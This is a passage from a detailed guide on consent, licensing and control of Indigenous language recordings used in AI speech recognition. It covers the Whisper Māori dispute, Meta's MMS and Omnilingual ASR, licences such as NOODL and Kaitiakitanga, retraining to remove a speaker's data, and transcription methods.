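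The language authority needs to sign only where a use affects other speakers. A public speech recognizer would represent the whole language, so the narrator should not have to answer for it alone. If she wanted to publish her own part of the story as a book, nobody else would need to sign, which answers much of the Lakota consortium's objection. These requirements would change with local custom. In some places the whole story would belong to the clan, or one named person would hold the song.

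The record should also include the date, the name of the person who explained the choices, and the language that person used. It should show whether the narrator heard an example of synthetic speech before she refused it, and who decides after her death. It should list her fee and state that she receives the same amount whatever she refuses, since otherwise she is being paid for permissions as well as her time.

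The narrator, or someone else entitled to hear the whole recording, should mark the start and end of the song and the clan passage before any software processes the file. Speech models usually train on short clips, so the office can easily leave out those that overlap the marked times. But if the office first uploads the full file to an online service to find the song, the company running that service will receive the clan passage.

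### Recordings made before machine learning

Most of the valuable material is older than any such record of consent. The speakers may have agreed to be recorded for a dictionary or a visiting professor, or may never have agreed at all. Many are dead, and some tapes are labeled only with the name of a village and a year.

Permission from the copyright holder, often the collector, is usually necessary, but it is little evidence that the speakers consented. Pine and the two organizations ask companies how they obtain consent from both copyright holders and Indigenous communities, including for material that counts as public domain. Broad wording in an old form is also little evidence that a speaker agreed to a new use. A fair approach is to let an old permission cover what the speaker could have pictured, such as listening or making a dictionary, and to ask again about everything else. This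 will leave some tapes unused for years, and a community may decide that it can't wait that long.

Heirs are the natural people to ask for consent to use a life story, a private conversation or anything that depends on one person's voice. They may remember what the speaker wanted, and they will be hurt most if a project goes wrong. But a speaker recorded in 1960 may have 40 living grandchildren who disagree. An heir may also have no authority over a ceremony that her grandfather described.

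For word lists, widely known stories and unnamed speakers, a community body is usually a better choice. It can deal with a thousand tapes far more quickly than a project can by writing to a thousand families. It can also play short, harmless clips at gatherings and, if someone recognizes a voice, leave the decision to the speaker's family. The danger is that a council will approve a whole collection at once to meet a funder's deadline.

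If nobody can yet say who should decide, the archive can restrict the recording, for example by letting relatives listen but barring all machine processing. Restriction's main advantage is that it can be reversed. But it needs a review date and someone responsible for finding out who should decide, or the recording will stay locked away, a problem communities have complained about for decades.

Some recordings are best left alone. A collector may have obtained them by deceit, or the people concerned may not want anyone listening to a ceremony even to find out what is on the tape. But tape decays and playback machines fail, so a recording left alone may eventually be lost. The archive should therefore ask the people concerned, as a separate question, whether they want a sealed preservation copy, which a technician can often make while listening to very little of the recording. They may prefer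 to let the recording perish, and that should be their decision.

### The UN Declaration and its legal force

People who object to how an outsider obtained their recordings often cite the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 31, the most relevant, recognizes Indigenous peoples' right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions, and their intellectual property over them. Article 13 recognizes their right to revitalize their languages and oral traditions and pass them on. A community could cite it to support building AI tools or to oppose an outsider's tool.

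Neither article mentions free, prior and informed consent, but Article 11 does. It calls for redress, which may include restitution and extends to intellectual, religious and spiritual property. Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain their consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.

These duties fall on states. A national archive that opened its Indigenous collections to AI developers would arguably be taking an administrative measure under Article 19, but a company that copied audio from a radio station's website would not. The Declaration is also not a treaty, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States all voted against it in 2007, though they later endorsed it. It has more weight where legislatures have acted on it. British Columbia in 2019 and Canada in 2021 passed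 laws committing their governments to align other laws with it. Elsewhere, a people with a grievance will usually have to rely on copyright, contract or its own code, as Standing Rock has done, and use the Declaration to support its case.

### Whisper and 1,381 hours of Māori

OpenAI trained Whisper, released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language. That is about 0.2% of the total, but a very large amount for a language with so few speakers.

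Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that turned down Lionbridge's offer, objected. It had already built its own speech recognition for Māori. Members of its Papa Reo language technology project set out their criticism in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The programmer Simon Willison (2023) highlighted its central questions: where did the developers get their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result openly?

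Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, interviewed Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones. Jones thinks generative AI can "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages, but was concerned that an organization outside Māori control had released a model of the Māori language. Jones said Māori should decide whether Apple's assistant Siri speaks their language. OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment.

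A public discussion on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, shows how little anyone but OpenAI could do once Whisper had been trained on Māori recordings. *Māori language governance & removal*, the opening post by mmitchell, proposed working with Māori on how others may use their data, and retraining Whisper without the language. Another user replied that only OpenAI could retrain the models, because it had published them without the training data. As a workaround, that user suggested changing how Whisper labels languages. Whisper first predicts a marker for the language of a recording, and a developer can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero. The model then stops producing transcripts labelled as Māori, but it still retains what it learned from the recordings.

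Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku answered that they only wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it. They did not want access to it. Speakers cannot give or refuse consent without this information. Unless OpenAI lists its sources, nobody outside the company can tell whether Te Hiku's own broadcasts are among the 1,381 hours, or even whether all of those hours are in Māori.

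### Meta's religious recordings and its later speech project

Meta has disclosed more about its sources. Its Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project, which produced the four Canadian voice models criticized in the June guidance, covered more than a thousand languages. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), a paper on religious texts in language technology, traces the transcribed speech to New Testament readings from Faith Comes By Hearing and two Bible websites. The project also used untranscribed recordings from the Global Recordings Network, a missionary organization, including Bible stories, evangelistic messages and songs.

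The MMS team gave its reasons for training on New Testament recordings in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023). It had consulted Christian ethicists and concluded that most Christians would not regard the New Testament as too sacred for machine learning. It accepted that this would not hold for every religion's texts, and mentioned the Quran. It also tested whether religious training data had skewed the language of its speech recognizers and found little bias compared with models trained on other material. The team cited earlier work too, including a project that built synthetic voices for 699 languages from similar sources.

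These are sensible answers to a question about scripture, but they leave out the people who read it aloud and the peoples whose languages they were speaking. A Christian ethicist can say whether the Gospel of Mark is too holy for a training set, but not whether a Cree-speaking reader would mind having their voice synthesized. The earlier projects show that the practice was common, but they don't show that the readers had agreed to it.

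Meta changed how it recruited speakers for a later system. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system that covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no speech recognizer had supported before. To reach languages with little digital presence, the team worked with local organizations that recruited and paid native speakers. The team planned to collect ten hours of speech in each of roughly 350 to 400 languages, with ten people recording an hour each. In some languages the team could not find ten speakers, so fewer people recorded for longer.

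Speakers chose from a pool of more than 1,500 prompts, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and could skip any they disliked. The team told speakers not to give personal information. Answers to prompts like these are much less likely than old stories to contain a family's song or a clan's secret, a benefit for consent that Keren and colleagues do not emphasize.

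The new approach applies to a small part of the audio. Newly recruited speakers recorded an average of ten hours in each of more than 300 languages, which is less than a thousandth of the 4.3 million hours used to train the underlying speech model. The rest came from public datasets, licensed collections and Meta's internal holdings. The team also gave lower priority to languages that earlier work such as MMS had covered, so people whose Bible recordings Meta had already used were less likely to be offered paid work under the better process.

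Meta also releases the new recordings openly, so participants had to accept the broadest form of use. Recruiting through a local organization does not by itself establish that a people's own representatives agreed. Keren and colleagues did not see anyone pressured by the payment, but they accept that some people could feel financial pressure to contribute and that some communities may prefer to volunteer.

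### The case for using public material

Keren and colleagues argue that declining to build speech recognition for small languages is itself a harmful decision, because oral archives stay unsearchable and young people may drift towards languages that work on their phones. Many researchers would add that anyone may learn from a published dictionary or a broadcast, and see no reason why software should need special permission. The law on this is unsettled. Chandran calls the use of scraped data a grey area and notes that when artists sued the image company Stability AI, it relied on fair use, a US doctrine that allows limited use of copyrighted work.

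*Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025), a study of Comanche, follows this practice while trying to respect the community. Its researchers took words, affixes and phrases only from public sources, cited every source, and published their dataset and code. They also recognize the Comanche Nation as the rightful steward of the language, which is in tension with publishing the dataset openly. Somebody had already published the words, but a steward would normally expect a say in whether to gather them into a dataset that anyone can download.

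Sámi language technologists make a better case for reuse because they start with the speakers' limited time. *Indigenous rights in, over or to research?* (Trosterud, Wiechetek and Kappfjell, 2025) presents the views of a group in Norway that builds tools for Sámi and other languages. About half of the group is Indigenous and 85% speak Sámi. They argue that where only a few elderly people are fluent, those people have limited hours left for language work. Collecting their words carelessly, or losing the results in an outdated platform or a company's closed product, wastes time that nobody can replace. The group therefore wants people to plan collection carefully and reuse what they collect, and it publishes its own data openly except where copyright or privacy prevents it.

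In their view, FAIR depends on CARE, so sharing data is a bad idea if it would damage the language community. They also point out that CARE doesn't settle who has the authority to control data when Indigenous people disagree about whether to share everything, something or nothing. They say researchers should explain the consequences of each choice and leave the decision to others. That is right about the researchers' role, but somebody still has to decide, and a consent record can at least show who made the decision.

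The claim that asking permission would leave languages unserved has weakened since 2023, partly because of Meta's own work. Its local partners found and paid speakers of hundreds of languages, many of them remote. Omnilingual ASR can also attempt a language absent from its training data if a speaker supplies a few transcribed recordings, though less accurately than after full training. A developer can therefore leave a language out and let its speakers choose whether to add it later. But no company could realistically ask everyone whose voice is in the 4.3 million hours of recordings the model is built on. A community that builds on such a model controls its own recordings but still benefits from those of other people, few of whom were asked.

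## Controlling data and models through licences, access and withdrawal

Developers can find recordings of Dholuo, which about five million people speak in Kenya, on one website under two very different licences. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* contains 120 hours of speech from 46 people reading sentences aloud, and anyone may use it for anything. *DhoNam* (2025), a similar collection, is free to developers in Kenya or India, but a company in California has to give something in return before it uses the recordings. Dholuo has far more speakers than most endangered languages, but a community of 300 also has to decide who else may have its recordings and what happens if a speaker wants hers back.

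### Six options for one dataset

Suppose a language office holds ten hours of transcribed speech. Its main options are these:

| Option | Who may use the data | On what terms | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone | None | Nobody, as there are no terms |
| Creative Commons with conditions | Anyone who meets the conditions | Credit; optionally no commercial use, no shared adaptations, or the same licence for adaptations | The copyright holder |
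| Kaitiakitanga | People whom the guardian permits | The guardian negotiates them and can end access | The guardian, originally Te Hiku Media |
| NOODL | Anyone, in two tiers | Credit and the same licence for adaptations; users in high-income countries also owe a benefit | The dataset provider |
| Esethu | Researchers anywhere; businesses by agreement | Free for research and for African businesses; other businesses pay | The owners and the partner that runs the licensing |
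| No release | People whom the holder lets in | The holder decides | Whoever has the files |

Releasing a work under CC0 gives up all rights in it, and the office could not reverse this later. Dataset creators do not always choose CC0 freely. In *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski (2026) reports that Chijioke Okorie, a South Africa-based legal scholar who co-designed NOODL, complains that funders of African datasets typically require it.

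The conditional Creative Commons licences are familiar but easy to misuse. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) audited more than twenty families of African language corpora. It found that nobody may publish a dataset that merges share-alike material with noncommercial material, and that a "NoDerivs" condition, which many people read as a ban on distortion, also rules out annotating the text. Some datasets carry contradictory terms. Mozilla Data Collective's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026), a collection of Luhya speech from Kenya, has a Creative Commons licence that allows redistribution and a note that forbids it without written permission.

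Under the Kaitiakitanga licence, Te Hiku Media remains the guardian (*kaitiaki* in Māori) of whatever people share with it. Te Hiku Media explains in the licence that it keeps this role because most Māori may lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so simply opening access would expose them to a digital form of colonization. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) compared the main licences and rated this one highest for data creators' control because it forbids commercial use without the guardian's agreement. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) proposed five further licences based on the Kaitiakitanga licence.

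Granting permission case by case takes staff. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku warns that its small team cannot answer every request and says that it gives priority to Indigenous communities. It also calls the licence "living", meaning that it will change the terms as needed. This flexibility is useful to a guardian but makes it harder for a business to plan around the terms.

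Withholding data is the form of control that takes the fewest resources, and projects sometimes do it because they have no suitable licence. Rajab and colleagues mention a project in Namibia that created more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, with English translations, but did not release them because its members could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who created the sentences.

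### NOODL's two tiers

NOODL stands for the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. Okorie and the Kenyan legal scholar Melissa Omino developed it with colleagues in 2024. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025), they borrow an argument from South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law could not treat blind and sighted readers as if they had the same access to books. Okorie and Omino think the same of a Nairobi startup and a multinational that download the same dataset, because only the multinational has the computers and staff to turn it quickly into a product. (Meta, which would owe a benefit under NOODL, helped to fund the article.)

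Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income may use, change and share the data for free. They must credit the creators and put adapted versions under the same licence. Users in high-income countries have the same duties and must also provide a benefit that the dataset provider specifies, such as money, computing power, training or a share in the work on the resulting product.

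According to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary from the Kenyan law centre that helped to develop the licence, users must provide the required benefit before they use the data. A user who breaks the terms loses all rights under the licence but regains them by fixing the breach within 30 days. If a country becomes high-income, its users have five years to adjust. The grant is otherwise irrevocable, so a provider cannot cancel it if a speaker changes her mind.

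Tarkowski, writing for the European think tank Open Future, reviewed the NOODL licence. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the review, and Mozilla projects had supported the licence's development, so the criticisms probably deserve more weight than the praise. By April 2026 only one dataset, DhoNam, used the licence, which community representatives had helped to choose. The licence leaves each provider to define the benefits, and Tarkowski found too few examples of how this should work. A language office could provide a short list of what companies owe, such as a fee for a small company and two paid internships for a large one.

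A more serious flaw is that Chinese AI companies fell into the free tier, because the World Bank did not class China as high-income. China has been close to the threshold for several years, but even if it crosses, its companies will have the five-year grace period. Sorting users by country would also work badly for many endangered languages, because a Sámi school in Norway or a First Nation in Canada would owe a benefit for using DhoNam even though a large technology company in Shenzhen would not.

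Commentators disagree about which commercial uses NOODL allows. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products based on the data only outside Africa and other developing countries. Tarkowski finds no general limit on commercial use in the legal text. A startup in Kisumu that sold Kenyans a Dholuo dictation app built on the data would breach the licence on Okorie and Omino's reading but not on Tarkowski's. A breach would be an odd outcome for a licence meant to help African businesses, so a provider should settle the point in writing before using NOODL.

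Enforcement is uncertain too. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who ignore the terms, let alone sue them. Okorie and Omino want governments to set a standard for all AI developers. A company that dislikes the terms can also use other data, such as the CC0 recordings of Dholuo or those in WAXAL, a speech collection from Google and African partners. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* emphasizes that the partners keep ownership of their data, but an owner who has released data openly can do little to stop anyone from using it.

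### Esethu and the income from fees

Lelapa AI, a South African research company, modelled the Esethu licence partly on NOODL but based its preferential commercial terms on ties to Africa. Researchers anywhere may use the data for noncommercial work. Businesses need a separate agreement, and the fee is waived for those with headquarters in Africa or majority-African ownership. Opening a small local office would satisfy a test based on location more easily than this one. The contract requires the data's owners to spend all proceeds on new recordings in isiXhosa or other African languages.

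Rajab and colleagues tried the licence on ten hours of isiXhosa, read aloud by eight paid speakers. They project that reinvested fees could expand the collection to 893 hours within a year, but their assumptions do not support this. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the first dataset's cost and grows by 20% a quarter. Over a year, that comes to about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two more hours at the same price. The requirement to reinvest fees is still worth copying, but a community should not count on fees to fund its recording program.

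### The open-access objection

NOODL's designers met resistance from advocates of open access, who feared that it would restrict a shared resource. The concern is partly valid for small languages, where a researcher may need to combine a word list, some radio transcripts and a Bible translation to have enough text to work with. Each custom licence makes combining them harder. Open copying also protects data against neglect. Van Gassen found that 402 of the 405 source links for one Congolese radio corpus were dead.

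Omino replies that communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Tarkowski adds that Creative Commons itself has long offered licences with conditions, and that a rich company can release a product before local developers have raised the money to start. To illustrate the harm, Okorie and Omino tell the story of four African researchers whose CC0 data ends up in a translation tool that their own schools cannot afford. The story is a composite based on conversations, so it is better evidence of what people fear than of how often such cases occur.

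The reply explains why identical terms can be unfair, but it does not solve the problem of combining datasets. One compromise is to release a small part of the data openly, such as a basic word list and a few hundred test sentences that the community is happy to publish, and keep voice recordings and stories under stricter terms.

### Copyright and the WIPO talks

These licences work only if the licensor holds a right that means others need permission to use the material. Usually that right is copyright, which covers a particular recording, a written story or the definitions in a dictionary, but not a language, its words or its grammar. An old song with no known author generally has no copyright owner. A 1996 treaty gives performers of folklore rights over recordings of their performances, but these rights belong to individuals and can expire after 50 years.

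Copyright does not always restrict AI training either. EU law lets companies copy material for data mining if they have lawful access to it and the rights holder has not opted out in a machine-readable way. Research organizations may ignore the opt-out. The conditions of a Creative Commons licence bind only people who need the copyright holder's permission, so they do not apply to copying that an exception like this allows. A noncommercial condition may therefore restrict AI companies less than a language office expects.

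Okorie and Omino point out that a data licence can also rest on contract, confidentiality or data-protection law. A contract can cover material that copyright does not, but it binds only the people who have agreed to it. It does not bind someone who receives a leaked copy, so it is very important who can download the files.

Countries have discussed filling these gaps at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, since 2001. In 2024 they adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose the origin of the genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge on which their inventions are based. It could help a people whose plant remedy appeared in a company's patent application, but it does not regulate training a model on their recordings. A separate draft text covers songs, stories, dances and other traditional cultural expressions. Governments have long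 disagreed about whether it should be binding, who would hold the rights and what to do about material that is already public. Until they agree, communities have to rely mainly on national law, contracts and physical control.

### Labels and custody

A community can state how it wants recordings of its people used even when it does not own the copyright, as the Passamaquoddy have done with recordings made in 1890. The Library of Congress, which holds the wax cylinders, worked with the tribe on restored digital copies and in 2018 added the tribe's Traditional Knowledge Labels to its catalogue. Local Contexts, a nonprofit, runs the label system, and each community adapts the wording. Through their labels, the Passamaquoddy ask listeners to credit the tribe, to use the recordings for education and not to sell them. The labels have no legal force of their own. A teacher who reads the catalogue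 will probably respect them, but a program that gathers audio files may not collect the labels too.

Mukurtu is free archive software that grew out of work with the Warumungu community in central Australia, and the Passamaquoddy use it for a collection of their own. Within its own website, it applies a community's rules about who can see each item. An administrator assigns the item to a group, such as one family or the women of a community, and other visitors cannot open it. This can keep a clan's story from the general public, but it cannot stop a permitted viewer from recording the screen.

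An archive that keeps the originals can give the community a formal role through its rules. A New Zealand audiovisual archive now recognizes Māori guardians as rights holders "on an equal footing with depositors and copyright holders", according to a notice on the news site Scoop. Under such a rule, the collector's consent alone would no longer be enough to authorize use of the material.

For data that outsiders may use, a gated download is a modest improvement on an open link. Hugging Face lets dataset owners require people to identify themselves and request access. The Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts both Dholuo collections, lets the organizations that supply datasets set their own terms. A gate gives the owner a list of names and evidence that each person accepted the conditions, but after the download the owner has to trust them to follow those conditions.

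Access through an interface gives the owner more control. The user sends a recording to the owner's server and gets a transcript back, but never receives the model or its training data. The owner can also cut off a user who breaks the rules. Te Hiku offers its Papa Reo tools this way, under a version of the Kaitiakitanga licence that keeps the broadcaster as guardian of the interface. But somebody has to pay for the server, people in villages without a connection cannot use it, and a customer could save thousands of transcripts and use them to train an imitation of the model.

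A language office can instead keep everything on its own computers, unlike the Hula project, which stores its sentences on a Google service. The office then has possession in the OCAP sense, but it is also responsible for backups, passwords and repairs. Keeping two encrypted copies of an elder's recordings in different towns is much safer than keeping the only copy on a single hard drive, and it need not cost much.

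Anything on a public page needs protection against scrapers. Site owners can use a text file called robots.txt to ask scrapers to stay away, but scrapers can ignore it. Hosting services can block the crawlers they recognize, though some pass as ordinary visitors. Requiring a login is more effective, but it makes the material harder for the community's own learners to reach. None of these measures affects copies that already exist elsewhere, and even Te Hiku Media's licence pages appear on an unrelated mirror site. Sensitive recordings should therefore not go on a public page.

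### UNESCO's data-commons incubator

Few small communities have someone who can negotiate a licence, run a server and answer requests. The GovLab, a US research centre, has joined Microsoft and UNESCO to train groups for this work. They promote data commons, in which a community decides collectively who may use its data and how it benefits from that use. *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes a program for five or six teams, which receive six months of workshops and mentoring and then present their plans to possible funders. Applications were open from June 18 to August 14, 2026, and had to be Indigenous-led and have institutional or community support.

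The incubator is meant to produce fundable proposals rather than working data commons. An earlier GovLab challenge on data commons drew more than 175 submissions, many of them about Indigenous languages and knowledge, so the incubator will reach few of the groups that want help. On October 21, UNESCO published the conclusions of a related meeting in New York, which called for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of system design. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) points out that these conclusions are not binding and that a technology company helped convene the meeting. Before joining the incubator, a team should ask whether Microsoft would have any access to its data and whether the plan would work equally well on another company's servers.

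### Taking one speaker out of a model

Suppose two years later one of the speakers in the office's ten hours of recordings asks for hers back. The office can easily delete the files, but training has already adjusted the model's numbers in response to her voice, and deleting the files does not change them. Her contribution is spread across those numbers, so a technician cannot simply find it and remove it.

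The office can remove her data from a small model by retraining it without her recordings. Training a speech recognizer with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) can take about ten hours on one graphics card, as it did for Ikema, a language of southern Japan. Renting the card for that long costs perhaps $20. The office removes her clips and transcripts, then fine-tunes the original base model again on everyone else's recordings. It cannot start from the old fine-tuned version, because that version was trained on her recordings. It also has to rebuild any word list that draws on her transcripts, delete the old model and its backups, and replace the model on every device. All this depends on someone having noted from the start which clips are hers and which models used them.

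The consequences depend on how much she recorded. If she supplied 30 minutes out of ten hours, the new recognizer will probably work about as well as the old one. If she supplied seven hours, retraining is just as simple, but only three hours of speech remain and the result may be too poor to use. The loss will be greater if she was the only speaker of her dialect. The office can measure the loss within a day by training the smaller version and testing both on the same recordings of other people.

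Collections often depend on very few speakers. IsiXhosa has millions of speakers, but only four people supply the 7.8 hours of training audio in Rajab and colleagues' dataset. If they recorded similar amounts, one withdrawal would remove about a quarter of that audio. Two other people supply all 40 minutes of test audio, so if one of them withdrew, the team would have only one speaker to test its speech recognizer on.

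Rajab and colleagues avoid the problem by making contributors' transfer of their recordings irrevocable, so that the dataset can continue. Speakers may still use South African privacy law to ask for corrections or limits on use. An irrevocable transfer is defensible for these speakers, who were adults paid to read a government magazine aloud, but it would be much harder to defend for an elder telling her family's stories.

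Before retraining, the office should ask the speaker what she objects to. She may want one story removed, or may dislike a company's use of the recognizer but not the school's. She might agree to let the old model run for six months while other people record replacements. If she refuses, the office should take her voice out, even if that means losing the recognizer. The office can lower that risk by spreading the recording across more people from the start.

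Retraining does not change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The office can take down the download page, publish a replacement and ask known users to switch, but it cannot make strangers delete their copies. Some of them may have used the old model to transcribe other recordings and trained new models on the results. If people can use the recognizer only through an interface, the office can replace it for everyone at once.

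### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Retraining from the base model removes the speaker's influence only if the base model was never trained on her voice. If her voice was also in the training data for a large base model such as Whisper, only the company that holds the data could retrain it without her recordings. That would cost far more than $20, and copies of the old version would remain in use.

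A community that has obtained consent for all its own recordings can still end up using a model whose base was trained on disputed data. Rajab and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's MMS, whose training audio included New Testament readings by people who may never have agreed to that use. Before fine-tuning, MMS transcribed isiXhosa with a word error rate of 35.6%. Fine-tuning on the team's own recordings reduced this to 31.0%, so most of the recognizer's ability came from Meta's data. The fine-tuning adjusted a small add-on called an adapter and left nearly all of the base model's parameters unchanged.

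The recognizer also inherits legal limits from its base model. Meta released MMS for noncommercial use only, so a South African company that may use the isiXhosa recordings for free would still need Meta's permission to sell a service that runs on this recognizer. A community cannot fix somebody else's base model, but it can tell speakers which one it plans to use while they can still object. It should also keep its recordings and transcripts in good order, separate from any model, so that it can switch to a better base model later.

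### What machine unlearning can promise

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a model without retraining all of it. One approach, known as SISA, has to be planned before training. Developers split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If a speaker withdraws her recordings, the developers delete them and retrain only the model that used them. This removes her influence, provided the model they started from was not trained on her recordings. But each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so SISA is poorly suited to a language with ten hours of recorded speech.

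Other methods alter the finished model, for example by training it to do badly on the speaker's clips while preserving its results on everyone else's. They take less computing than retraining a large model, but a poor score on her clips does not prove that her influence has gone. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models from which selected texts had apparently been removed. With some methods, the models retained on average 21% of the material meant to be removed. That rose to 83% after the team compressed the models, a routine step for running them on smaller computers. These were text models, not speech recognizers, but the result is a reason to distrust any supplier who offers unlearning as a substitute for retraining.

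A language office can promise to delete a speaker's recordings and, by a stated date, to retrain without them any small model it controls. For models it has published, it can promise only to stop distributing them and to ask others to do the same. If a company's base model was trained on her voice, the office can stop using that model, but it cannot promise that the company will remove her data.

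## Transcribing and annotating recordings

Once a community has settled who controls its recordings, someone still has to find out what they contain. PARADISEC, an archive based in Australia, holds more than 21,000 hours of audio in about 1,400 languages, and many of the recordings have no transcript. Without transcripts, a woman looking for her grandfather's account of a flood may have to listen to tapes for weeks.

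### The transcription bottleneck

*Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports that for each hour of audio, professional transcribers of English need three to six hours and, in the United States, charge about $90 to $180. Endangered languages take far longer. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Supporting Endangered Language Documentation* (Prud'hommeaux, Jimerson and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of 40 hours per hour of audio for a transcript in words and 60 for one that records every sound. At 40 hours, transcribing PARADISEC's collection would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work, a problem linguists call the transcription bottleneck.

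Transcription is slow because the transcriber has to replay each phrase, decide where one word ends and the next begins, choose a spelling, and often ask a speaker what was meant. In many places, few people are used to writing the language. Bambara has millions of speakers in Mali, but most schooling there is in French. Diarra and colleagues hired ten Bambara speakers to correct machine drafts of 53 hours of speech. Six of the nine who answered a survey had studied written Bambara for less than three years. Observers watched three of the ten for a day and found they needed about 30 hours of work per hour of audio, even with the drafts. The team estimates 36 hours for people working at home, where the power often fails. An earlier Bambara project without drafts took about 60 hours per hour of audio, but it used different software, so drafts may not explain the whole difference.

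### How to build a recognizer

The first step is to cut a recording into short clips, usually at pauses, and mark who is speaking in each. Most field linguists do this in ELAN, a free program that stores the start and end times of each clip with its text.

Next, somebody transcribes a sample by hand. In *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck*, Liang and Levow (2025) fine-tuned two of Meta's base models, MMS and XLS-R, on 10 to 120 minutes of transcribed speech in each of five languages. Accuracy improved quickly up to about an hour and more slowly after that. MMS did better with less than an hour of speech, but XLS-R was about as good with two hours. Some languages need more training data. Transcripts of Cicipu, a Nigerian language, use 93 different characters because they mark tone and nasal vowels, and after ten minutes of training both models got nearly every character wrong.

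*Easper* (Mahmudi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which recordings to transcribe first in three languages of Vanuatu. Choosing recordings that often repeated the same words tended to reduce errors fastest, while choosing the cleanest audio helped less. A story with a refrain may therefore be a better start than a quiet interview covering many subjects, even if the story was recorded beside a noisy road.

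The third step is fine-tuning. Easper, the free program that Mahmudi and colleagues built, checks the ELAN files for clips that overlap or run longer than 30 seconds. It also lists how often each word and character occurs, which helps expose inconsistent spelling. The user then uploads the clips and transcripts to Google's cloud service, trains the model there and downloads it. The model takes up less than a gigabyte and can transcribe new recordings offline on an ordinary laptop.

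It also helps to give the model one symbol for each sound. *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (Daul, Tosolini and Bowern, 2025) compares two models trained on Yan-nhangu, an Australian language whose spelling uses letter pairs such as "ny" for a single sound. The model that treated each pair as one symbol made 1,434 errors on the test recordings, while the model that treated the letters separately made 1,654.

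The trained model then has to turn sound into text. Many recognizers for small languages use a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model divides the audio into very short frames, typically 50 a second. For each frame it estimates the probability of every letter, and of a "blank" that stands for no letter. The software picks the likeliest symbol in each frame, merges neighbouring repeats and deletes the blanks. Take *umatti*, which means "coming here" in Ikema, the language of southern Japan. Ten frames might give:

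u u m a a t – t i i

This reduces to *umatti*. Without the blank, the software would merge the two t's and write *umati*.

With CTC, people also don't have to mark when a speaker pronounces each letter. Suppose a clip has three frames and its transcript is "ti". Five sequences reduce to that transcript: t t i, t i i, – t i, t – i, and t i –. The probability of each sequence is the product of the probabilities of its three symbols, and the probability of the transcript is the sum of all five sequences' probabilities. Training adjusts the model to raise that sum.

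Unlike a CTC model, Whisper predicts each piece of text partly from the text it has already produced, which makes its output fluent but also lets it invent words. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) tested it on interviews with Chinese elders in New Zealand. When one man said "go to hell" in Cantonese and then in Taishanese, a related variety, two versions of Whisper, both set to expect English, wrote "New Zealand or New Zealand". A CTC model's mistakes usually resemble the sounds in the recording, and the model tends to keep the hesitations and false starts that a linguist may want.

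People correct the model's draft transcripts, add them to the training data and retrain the model. The next drafts should then need less correction. Throughout, the project should record whose voice is in each clip so that it can find a speaker's clips if they withdraw.

### Character and word error rates

Software scores a draft transcript by comparing it with a correct one. The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number missing, I the number added, and N the number in the correct transcript. The character error rate uses the same formula but counts characters.

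Suppose the correct transcript has *umatti* and the draft has *uma tti*. Every letter is right, but the software counts *uma* as a wrong word and *tti* as an added one. The correct transcript has only one word, so two errors give a word error rate of 200%. The character error rate is about 17%, because the draft adds one space to a six-letter word, or zero if the software ignores spaces.

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang, 2026) compares two people's transcripts of the same Ikema recording. One person wrote a word as it sounds in speech, while the other split the same word into its parts. The transcripts had a word error rate of 46% and a character error rate of 17% when scored against each other, so no speech recognizer could closely match both.

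Fieldworkers tend to prefer the character error rate, which Mahmudi and colleagues describe as close to the number of keystrokes a correction takes. *End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Amith, Shi and Castillo García, 2021) argues that the better test is how much human effort a recognizer saves.

A transcription tool can also have a low word error rate but fail in the language a project aims to document. Whisper's best word error rate on the New Zealand interviews was 12.1%, measured on a passage of less than ten minutes. It processed all 12 hours and 42 minutes of interviews in five hours, before any correction. But Wong and colleagues found the drafts useful only for the English parts, and the archive was made for the Cantonese and Taishanese. They recommend spending people's time on the non-English parts.

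### The Ikema study

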